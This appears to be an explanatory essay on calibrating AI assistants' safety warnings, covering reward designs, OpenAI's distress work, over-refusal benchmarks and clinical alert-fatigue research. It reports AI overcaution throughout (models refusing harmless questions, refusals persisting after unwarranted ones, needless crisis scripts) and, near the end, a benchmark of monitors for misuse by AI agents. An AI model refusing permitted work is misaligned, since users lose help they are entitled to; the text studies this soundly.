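Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both scored from 0 to 1. An answer gets a safety score of 0 if it seriously violates the policy, 1 if it complies fully, and something in between if the violation is borderline. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative.

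Suppose someone asks how car thieves work, which the policy allows a model to answer only in general terms. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The overview wins easily. A reward that depended only on whether the model had correctly refused would have no reason to prefer it.

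Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training, while those in the second, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 real requests on topics related to illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
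|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

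On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe answers in the controlled pair rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This is one of the larger gains, but it is less impressive than it looks because a model can gain a point by explaining its refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, and safety education that doesn't help with the task scores 2.

The method is well suited to teaching a model what to leave out of an answer, but it may not teach it when earlier messages call for adding something. On Thursday, a reply that dealt only with the ibuprofen could still get full marks for safety because it would contain no forbidden content, and so could a reply with three needless caveats. Only the helpfulness score could penalize these mistakes, and only if its designers had anticipated them. The main tests covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate speech and private information, so they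 don't show how the method affects advice about medicines or conversations with people in distress.

### Training for conversations about distress

OpenAI took a more specialized approach to distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes written guides to three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide or self-harm, and those in which the user seems to rely on ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships. Each guide explains how to recognize such a conversation and describes good and bad replies. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the models' replies.

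OpenAI then tested the updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations. An automated grader scored more than 1,000 conversations of each kind against the guides, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed a smaller number of replies.

| Conversations about | Replies that met the guide, before and after the update | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% → 92% | 39% |
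| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% |

In the automated grading, bad replies about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the experts saw a reduction of 39%. However, these reductions have different baselines. The automated comparison used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms, while the experts compared the update with the older GPT-4o. The gap may also exist because OpenAI used the same guides to train and grade the model, which may have learned to satisfy them in ways that matter less to a psychiatrist.

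The experts also often disagreed with each other. They gave the same verdict on whether a reply was acceptable in 71% to 77% of cases. If each reply had a correct verdict, and the experts judged independently and were equally accurate, each would be right about 82% to 87% of the time. A developer who relied on one expert per reply would therefore train the model on many wrong labels.

OpenAI also reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. That is hard to reconcile with its May 2026 tests of safety summaries, in which ChatGPT before the update failed at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The later tests were probably harder, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single percentage.

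The most important omission is how often the model reacts needlessly in ordinary conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a model answered 1% of the other messages with a crisis script, it would send about 20 needless scripts for every message that showed such signs. A test that includes only difficult conversations about distress cannot detect these needless responses.

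### When caution outlasts its cause

An earlier message can also make a model too cautious about a later one. If a model refuses to discuss lethal doses for someone's crime novel, it may still be too cautious when they ask how a coroner writes a report. The refusal becomes part of the conversation the model responds to, so it could make another refusal more likely, much as earlier concessions seemed to encourage further ones in Salmani and Lewis's tests.

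*Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models recover after an unwarranted refusal. A simulated user with a harmless purpose gets a refusal, then continues the conversation in a way that reveals the purpose. In one variant, the user moves to a related subject without repeating the question or explaining themselves. For example, after the model refuses a question about persuasion techniques, the user might ask about rhetoric instead. This is realistic because people often respond to an unwarranted refusal by trying a different approach. The benchmark doesn't cover cases where the model answered the sensitive question and only became wary afterwards, which would need a separate test.

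Better refusals would not solve the problem. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on making safe responses more informative, and proposes a method that steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. The novelist would get a more polite reply but still no answer to the question about the coroner.

A developer can instead train a model to be less cautious in general, as OpenAI did in March 2026 after users complained that GPT-5.2 Instant refused harmless questions and sounded preachy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) shows how the old and new models responded to a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant began by explaining at length what it would not calculate. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for details such as the arrow's weight and started on the physics.

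The change may have made the model worse at handling conversations about self-harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the new model did worse than its predecessor on tests involving self-harm, including simulated conversations in which the user adapts to each reply. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and it doesn't say that removing caveats caused the worse test results.

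In the health results, the new model was about 4 points better at asking for important missing information but about 10 points worse at finding out more before referring someone to a professional. Cutting caveats therefore doesn't by itself teach a model to ask the right question at the right time. Teaching that probably requires training examples in which the same request deserves different answers.

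### A proposal: one request, four histories

The following design is an untested proposal. The developer writes a request, such as "How much ibuprofen can I take for my knee?", and puts it at the end of several different conversations. The table also shows a version for distress.

| History | Before the question about ibuprofen | Before a question about finding a dog a new home | Right response |
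|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | User talked about running | User talked about moving abroad | Just answer |
| Worrying | User takes "blood-pressure tablets" and "something for swollen ankles" | User wrote about being a burden on the family | Answer, and warn or ask |
| Resolved | User took both, but a doctor stopped them last month | User felt like a burden last year, has recovered, and has a new landlord who bans pets | Just answer |
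| Unrelated | User asked about a parent's tablets | User was writing a story about a character who feels like a burden | Just answer |

The model learns most from the last two histories. Without them, it could get every example right by reacting to words such as "blood-pressure tablets" or "burden", and would not have to work out whose tablets they are or whether the facts still hold.

The reward could start from the safe-completion formula, *h* × *s* (helpfulness times safety), and subtract penalties for three mistakes: missing a danger, warning needlessly, and repeating a warning when nothing has changed. The penalty might be 20 points for a missed danger and 1 for a needless warning. A plain answer and an answer with a short warning would have similar scores for helpfulness and safety, so which one earns the higher reward would depend on the penalties.

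It's uncertain which users need a warning, since somebody with swollen ankles may or may not be taking a diuretic. As in the threshold formula, the better choice depends on the chance that the user needs one. For the worrying history, with an invented chance of 30%, silence loses 20 × 0.3 = 6 points on average and a warning loses 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, so the model learns to warn.

| History | Chance that a warning is needed | Penalty for silence | Penalty for warning | What the model learns |
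|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1.00 | Don't warn |
| Worrying | 30% | 6.00 | 0.70 | Warn |
| Resolved | 2% | 0.40 | 0.98 | Don't warn |
| Unrelated | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | Don't warn |

These penalties put the threshold at 1/21, or about 4.8%, the same as in the earlier example that counted lost attention.

If the developer considers a needless warning almost harmless and sets its penalty at 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.05%, and the model learns to warn after all four histories, including the one about running. If the developer instead sets both penalties at 1, the threshold is 50%. After the worrying history, silence then loses 0.3 points on average and a warning loses 0.7, so the model never warns. Both models can interpret the history, but they ignore it because the same action scores best whatever the history contains.

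To stop the model from repeating warnings, the developer has to penalize repeats and also cancel the penalty for silence once the user has been warned. Suppose the assistant has already warned the user with the swollen ankles, who then asks about ibuprofen again. If the model loses 1 point for an unchanged repeat on top of the usual penalty, it loses 1.7 points on average by repeating the warning. It would still lose 6 by staying silent, so it would repeat the warning every time. The developer has to restore the penalty for silence when a new fact, such as vomiting, raises the risk. This reward scheme implements the repetition rule proposed earlier.

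If one training conversation in four is dangerous but only one real conversation in 1,000 is, the model will learn to greatly overestimate the danger. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 would imply a 77% chance of danger in the training set, which is above the threshold, but a 1% chance in real use, which is below it. The developer could correct this by giving each safe example 333 times as much weight, or by including many more ordinary conversations.

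### Cautious graders and annoyed users

Developers usually need another model to judge thousands of answers, and these graders may be too cautious. Yuan and colleagues say that their classifier of users' intent tended to be too cautious, labelling some ambiguous requests as malicious.

When the penalty for missing a danger is large, even a slight bias in the grader can make a model warn far too often. Suppose a missed danger carries a penalty of 20 and an unnecessary warning a penalty of 1, and the grader wrongly decides that 5% of harmless conversations needed a warning. If the model can't predict which ones, its average penalty in these conversations is 20 × 0.05 = 1 for staying silent and 0.95 for warning, so it does best by warning everybody. A developer who sees too many warnings might blame the model, even though the grader's errors caused them.

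Taking the majority verdict of three graders would cut a 5% error rate to about 0.7% if their errors were independent, but three copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. Matched histories work better for facts about medicines. The developer who wrote the history knows whether the user takes a diuretic, so the grader only has to check whether the answer contains a warning. Distress is harder to grade because the right response is a matter of judgement, as the disagreement among OpenAI's experts shows. For those conversations, a developer could apply the large penalty only where several experts agree that the model missed something.

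User ratings are likely to discourage warnings, including useful ones. A user whose kidneys stay healthy because of a warning never finds out what it prevented, and sees only a longer answer with unwelcome advice. Someone in despair may resent being asked how they are. If most warnings are needless, users will also have good reason to dislike most of them, and a model trained to please users could stop giving the few that matter too.

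GPT-5.3 Instant is a possible example, but a weak one, because its worse results on self-harm tests may have had another cause. The complaints that led to it were also reasonable, judging by the archery answer. Ratings are most trustworthy for conversations in which the developer already knows that no warning was needed. Where a warning was needed, a developer could use ratings to choose between two wordings, but not to decide whether to warn.

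## Measuring missed risks, needless warnings and fatigue

Researchers blame alert fatigue for many problems but rarely explain how to tell whether a hospital has it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians. Twelve reported how many alerts appeared and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one review had an explicit measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts. That number measures a possible cause of fatigue but doesn't show how clinicians responded.

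Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other influences such as seasonal workload. This suits the idea of fatigue better because it measures a change in behaviour and counts overriding a useless alert as appropriate. They acknowledge that the measure still needs testing. Statistical significance alone is also a weak criterion. A company with millions of conversations could find a fall from 50.0% to 49.8% significant, so it should decide in advance how large a fall would matter.

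### Why the override rate misleads

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) compared 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul with the patients' records.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

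Doctors overrode 355 of the alerts (92.9%), but 340 of those overrides were justified. The serious problem was the other 15, in which doctors overrode more than half of the 28 relevant alerts. If they had accepted those 15 alerts, the override rate would still have been 89%, so a hospital that watched only this rate would hardly have noticed the improvement.

The overall rate of appropriate responses has the opposite fault, because it can be high even when doctors ignore every alert. It was 92.4%, but a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have scored 92.7%. Ray and colleagues' measure should therefore be calculated separately for alerts that warranted action. In Seoul, doctors responded appropriately to 46% of these. There were only 28 such alerts, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%, and a hospital would need many more to detect a decline. Park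 and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often override and left out drug interactions, so their percentages are not typical of all alerts.

Ray and colleagues suggest also comparing override rates across types of alert. If fatigue made clinicians dismiss everything, the rates should be similar. Large differences suggest that clinicians still tell the alerts apart, and that inappropriate overrides come from misjudgement or poor design. Their example is Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatients in Boston, reported in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

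| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

These clinicians were evidently selective, since they overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts and were usually right to override the allergy ones. Ray and colleagues conclude that interaction alerts like these may need clearer descriptions of the danger, and that simply showing fewer could remove useful warnings. That conclusion depends on the disputed figure of 12%. If Slight and colleagues are right that most of the interaction overrides were appropriate, many of those alerts were unnecessary.

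Equal override rates across alert types would not prove fatigue, since every type might be equally useless. Clinicians could also be fatigued when the rates differ. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of fatigue as declining responsiveness to a particular type of alert, so clinicians could be tired of one type and still attentive to another.

Following the same alerts over several years is more informative. In the same review, the override rate for allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, so the share of alerts accepted fell by about a quarter. But the alerts may also have become less relevant in that time, and we can't distinguish that from fatigue using the override rate alone.

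The developer of an AI assistant can avoid some of these problems by planning the measurements before launch. The design below is an untested proposal that borrows from hospital practice. Testing begins offline with prepared conversations, continues in shadow mode with real ones, and ends with users who see the warnings.

### Offline tests with matched conversations

The offline test can use the same four histories as the training proposal (harmless, worrying, resolved and unrelated), but with new examples that the model has not practised on. Graders look for four faults:

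- **Missed danger:** after the worrying history, the assistant neither warns nor asks a useful question.
- **Needless warning:** it warns after any of the other three.
- **Repeat:** it gives the same warning again although nothing has changed.
- **Vagueness:** it warns that some medicines may interact, without naming the user's medicines, the harm and what to do.

The developer should score each set of four histories as a whole, counting it as correct only when all four answers are right. If each conversation counted separately, a model that never warns would score 75%, because it is right about three of the four, and a model that always warns would score 25%. Both score zero when the set is scored as a whole.

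To test for repeated warnings, the developer has to continue the conversation after the first one. The simulated user asks about ibuprofen again, which should not trigger the full warning, and then mentions vomiting, which should. The developer should also vary how far back the important fact appears, from a few messages to several hundred, because safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

If the assistant gives no needless warnings in 600 harmless conversations, its true rate is probably below about 0.5%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives approximately the same limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations with no needless warnings. The conversations must differ in substance, because 600 made by changing the names in 20 templates would give much weaker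 evidence.

A rough estimate of the miss rate requires fewer dangerous conversations. If the assistant misses the danger in 20 out of 200, its true miss rate on similar conversations is probably between 7% and 15%.

### Shadow mode

A model that does well on prepared data may do worse on new cases. *The silent trial* describes a medical AI model for detecting obstructed kidneys. On held-back test data, it gave an obstructed kidney a higher score than an unobstructed one 90% of the time. In its first trial on new patients, which did not affect their care, this fell to 50%, the same as guessing. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney, so doctors would have received an alert about every patient if it had gone straight into use.

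Hospitals also use silent periods to find out how many alerts to expect. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* reports that three alerts about end-of-life care would have appeared 844 times in about 9,000 emergency visits. In *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)*, researchers ran an opioid alert silently for a month to test the programming and count alerts, then for another month to adjust its triggers. There is no standard way to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge differences in how researchers run them and what they measure.

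An assistant would send the user its usual reply and privately log any warning that the new system would have added. The developer can then count warnings per 100 conversations, but should also count them per user, because a low average could hide a small group, probably people with several illnesses, who would get a warning every day.

The developer can also use the log to compare thresholds before choosing one. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* does this for emergencies in children's intensive care. It plots the number of alerts per patient per day against the share of emergencies that had an alert in the previous 24 hours, with and without a pause after each alert. A similar chart for an assistant would show how many extra warnings users would get for each additional combined risk caught, and how many of those warnings a rule against repeats would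 remove.

Experts then judge a random sample of the logged warnings. With a sample of 400, they can estimate the share that were warranted to within about five percentage points. They should see only what the assistant knew at the time, and at least two should review each case independently. Park and colleagues' reviewers agreed only moderately about whether alerts were relevant (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and even less about whether doctors had responded appropriately (0.28). Nearly every case fell into one category, which can lower kappa, but such low agreement is still a reason to settle the criteria on a pilot sample first.

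Missed dangers are harder to find because they are in the conversations without a warning. In the earlier invented example, a detector missed 10 dangers among almost 99,000 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 1,000 of these would probably contain none. Experts should therefore mostly review conversations just below the threshold and those that mention several medicines, but also check some at random.

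Shadow mode tends to overestimate the number of warnings in real use. Users who never see a warning carry on as before, so the log records later warnings that an earlier one might have prevented. If Wednesday's warning had persuaded the user with the sore back to stop taking ibuprofen, the assistant would not have needed to warn about it again on Thursday.

There is also an ethical problem, because the system may detect a serious danger without warning anyone. The assistant's existing safeguards should stay on throughout, and a reviewer should see the most urgent cases quickly enough to act. The developer also needs users' permission before experts read conversations about their health.

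### Measuring how real users respond

Once users can see the warnings, the developer should keep counting them per 100 conversations and also estimate how much of users' time they take. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours, or roughly five seconds each, and adds that nobody knows the best number of alerts. The developer can also use the ratio in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, which is the number of times an alert appeared divided by the number of times someone completed the recommended action. If an assistant gives 40 warnings for each one that a user acts on, most are probably needless or badly written.

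The main measure should be the share of users who respond appropriately to a warranted warning. For ibuprofen, this could mean choosing another painkiller, promising to call a pharmacist or correcting a mistake about who takes the medicines. Many users will say nothing, so the developer could ask a random sample a few days later what they did. It could also count how many conversations end with the danger unresolved, much like Penda's "left in red" rate.

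Plotting this share against the number of earlier warnings could be badly misleading. Suppose half of users heed every warning and half heed none. The response rate for the first warning is 50%. The users who heeded it stop taking ibuprofen and need no second warning, so the second goes only to people who never respond, and the rate falls to zero. The chart would appear to show severe fatigue although nobody's attention had changed.

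Random assignment solves this problem. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that advise people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose assigning some people to receive advice throughout, others to receive none, and the rest to start or stop receiving it at different, randomly chosen times.

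Here are invented results from the eighth week of such a trial:

| Group | Share avoiding the dangerous combination |
|---|---|
| Never warned | 20% |
| First warned in week 8 | 60% |
| Warned when necessary since week 1 | 35% |

All three groups are measured in the same week, so a news story about painkillers would affect them equally. The first warning has an effect of 40 percentage points (60 − 20). Repeated exposure has an effect of −25 points (35 − 60), which Wang and Baiocchi call the *habituation effect*. The total benefit is therefore 15 points. A trial with only the never-warned and always-warned groups would measure only this total, and the developer might then rewrite a warning that had worked well the first time. The habituation effect includes every consequence of repeated exposure, so it could also reflect learned distrust.

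If people who stop receiving warnings then do worse than people who never received any, they may have come to rely on the assistant to notice dangers for them.

The developer should randomize users rather than individual warnings. If each warning were shown or hidden at random, the same person would be in both groups, and earlier warnings could affect how they behaved when a later one was hidden. The warning system must also stay the same during the trial, which is inconvenient for companies that update their models often. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering new validation after any change to a model or its instructions.

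Wang and Baiocchi's design needs more participants because it divides them among more groups. It also requires withholding warnings from some people, which would be unacceptable for serious dangers. For those dangers, the developer can instead warn everyone and either compare two versions of the warning or vary how many minor warnings people see beforehand.

### How many people a fatigue test needs

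The required number of people depends mostly on the size of the fall that the developer wants to detect. A trial needs about 106 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, the difference between early and late refusals in Anthropic's tester study. This assumes the usual 5% two-sided significance level. The formula is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

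where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 388 people per group. Both figures assume that each person contributes one result, because ten responses from one person tell us less than one response from each of ten people.

Warranted warnings are rare, so even the smaller trial could be slow. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous combination, finding 106 cases per group would take at least 106,000 conversations per group. Planted tests, like the altered commands in Anthropic's study, require far fewer conversations because every participant gets a test.

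A planted warning must not concern anyone's real medicines, since a false warning about lisinopril could lead someone to stop a drug they need. Planted warnings also make users less likely to trust real ones. If a user normally gets one correct warning a month, adding one planted warning makes half of that month's warnings false. Fake warnings about suicide or violence would be even worse, and no developer should use them on people who may be in distress.

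In a safer test, volunteers would help an invented patient choose medicines. They would agree beforehand to hidden checks, without knowing when these would occur. After a random number of ordinary warnings, the assistant would warn about a serious combination, and the researchers would record whether the volunteer changed the choice. The researchers would explain everything at the end. In Vance and colleagues' experimental app store, students similarly made choices that felt real but could do no harm.

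Volunteers may care less about an invented patient than about their own health, and they know someone is studying them. Planted tests are therefore better for comparing people who have seen few warnings with those who have seen many than for predicting how many real users would act on a warning.

### What AI benchmarks score

Early tests of over-refusal used single messages. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes XSTest as measuring how often models refuse safe requests because the wording resembles that of a harmful one. An example would be a question about killing a frozen computer program. OR-Bench also measures needless refusals of single messages. These tests can detect when a model reacts to alarming words, but they include no earlier messages, so they cannot measure how well it uses conversation history. According to Mishra and colleagues, safety evaluation still mainly examined single exchanges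 in July 2026.

A model's single-message scores can be a poor guide to how it handles longer conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scores replies to teenagers and gives a negative score to any reply that makes a danger worse. InternLM2.5-20B had the best single-message results but not the best conversation results. It received six negative scores in the tests where understanding a request depended on earlier messages.

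Other recent benchmarks measure needless refusals over several messages. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gives models 30 scenarios of 20 safe prompts each and finds that refusals increase as the conversation goes on. Each prompt comes with at most the model's four latest replies, so this test can't show whether a model remembers a fact from the beginning. *Useless but Safe?* scores each conversation on how useful it becomes and on its most harmful reply. Conversations that started with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as the others, which is evidence against refusing first as a precaution.

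*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) comes closest to the matched histories proposed above. It pairs safe and unsafe versions of conversations that include images and counts both missed dangers and over-refusal. In some of its examples, a model refused when the danger became explicit but ignored the earlier messages when handling a later question.

The timing of a response also matters. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) used about 6,200 artificial transcripts to test software that monitors AI agents for misuse. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful step and the moment the agent carries out the overall goal.

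Some of the cases involve a harmful goal spread over several requests. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts, one monitor flagged 95.6% of these cases at some point, but at its best setting it flagged only 16.6% within the allowed period. The best monitor flagged about 50% within that period. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. Monitors also tended to flag agents that had refused a harmful request. Even monitors designed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of immediate refusals in most of the models tested.

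An early flag is a bigger fault in this benchmark than it would be for someone taking medicines by accident, who benefits from a warning before the danger arises. But an allowed period for warnings could still be useful. For the user with the sore back, it would open on Wednesday, when the assistant first knows about all three drugs, and close when the user takes the next ibuprofen tablet. Neither a general warning on Monday nor a correct one after the tablet would count.

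These benchmarks all score what models or monitors do, not how people respond to repeated warnings. An assistant could therefore do well on all of them and still lead its users to skip its advice.

### A two-week study with real users

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 45 frequent users, using a browser extension in which a second AI model checks each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. In the first week, the extension logged its warnings without showing them. In the second, it showed a small label under each reply, which users could click for details.

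The extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week. Many flags repeated a recent one, and grouping the repeats left about 31 separate warnings per 100 replies. Despite this high rate, 33 of the 45 users said the frequency was about right, and 44 said the tool made them more aware of possible harms.

Their behaviour changed much less. Users questioned or checked the chatbot's claims in 8.7% of their next messages after a hidden flag and in 10.8% after a visible one, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers could not see whether people checked facts elsewhere, so the true effect may be larger. Still, asking users whether warnings help cannot replace measuring what they do.

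The study cannot show whether users would tire of the warnings. One week is short, and everyone had the hidden week first. Participants could also earn a bonus of up to $40 for rating at least 25 warnings, which gave them a reason to keep reading them. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a longer study, looked for habituation among people doing AI code review and found signs of it in their approval rates over time, but not in the language they used. Approval rates, however, have the same weakness as override rates.

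Elangovan and colleagues also noticed that some users took the label "No issues detected" as confirmation that the reply was accurate, although the extension had only failed to find a problem. Counting warnings would not reveal this effect. Users of a medical assistant could draw the same conclusion when it gives no warning, so a developer should also test whether people become less careful in those cases.
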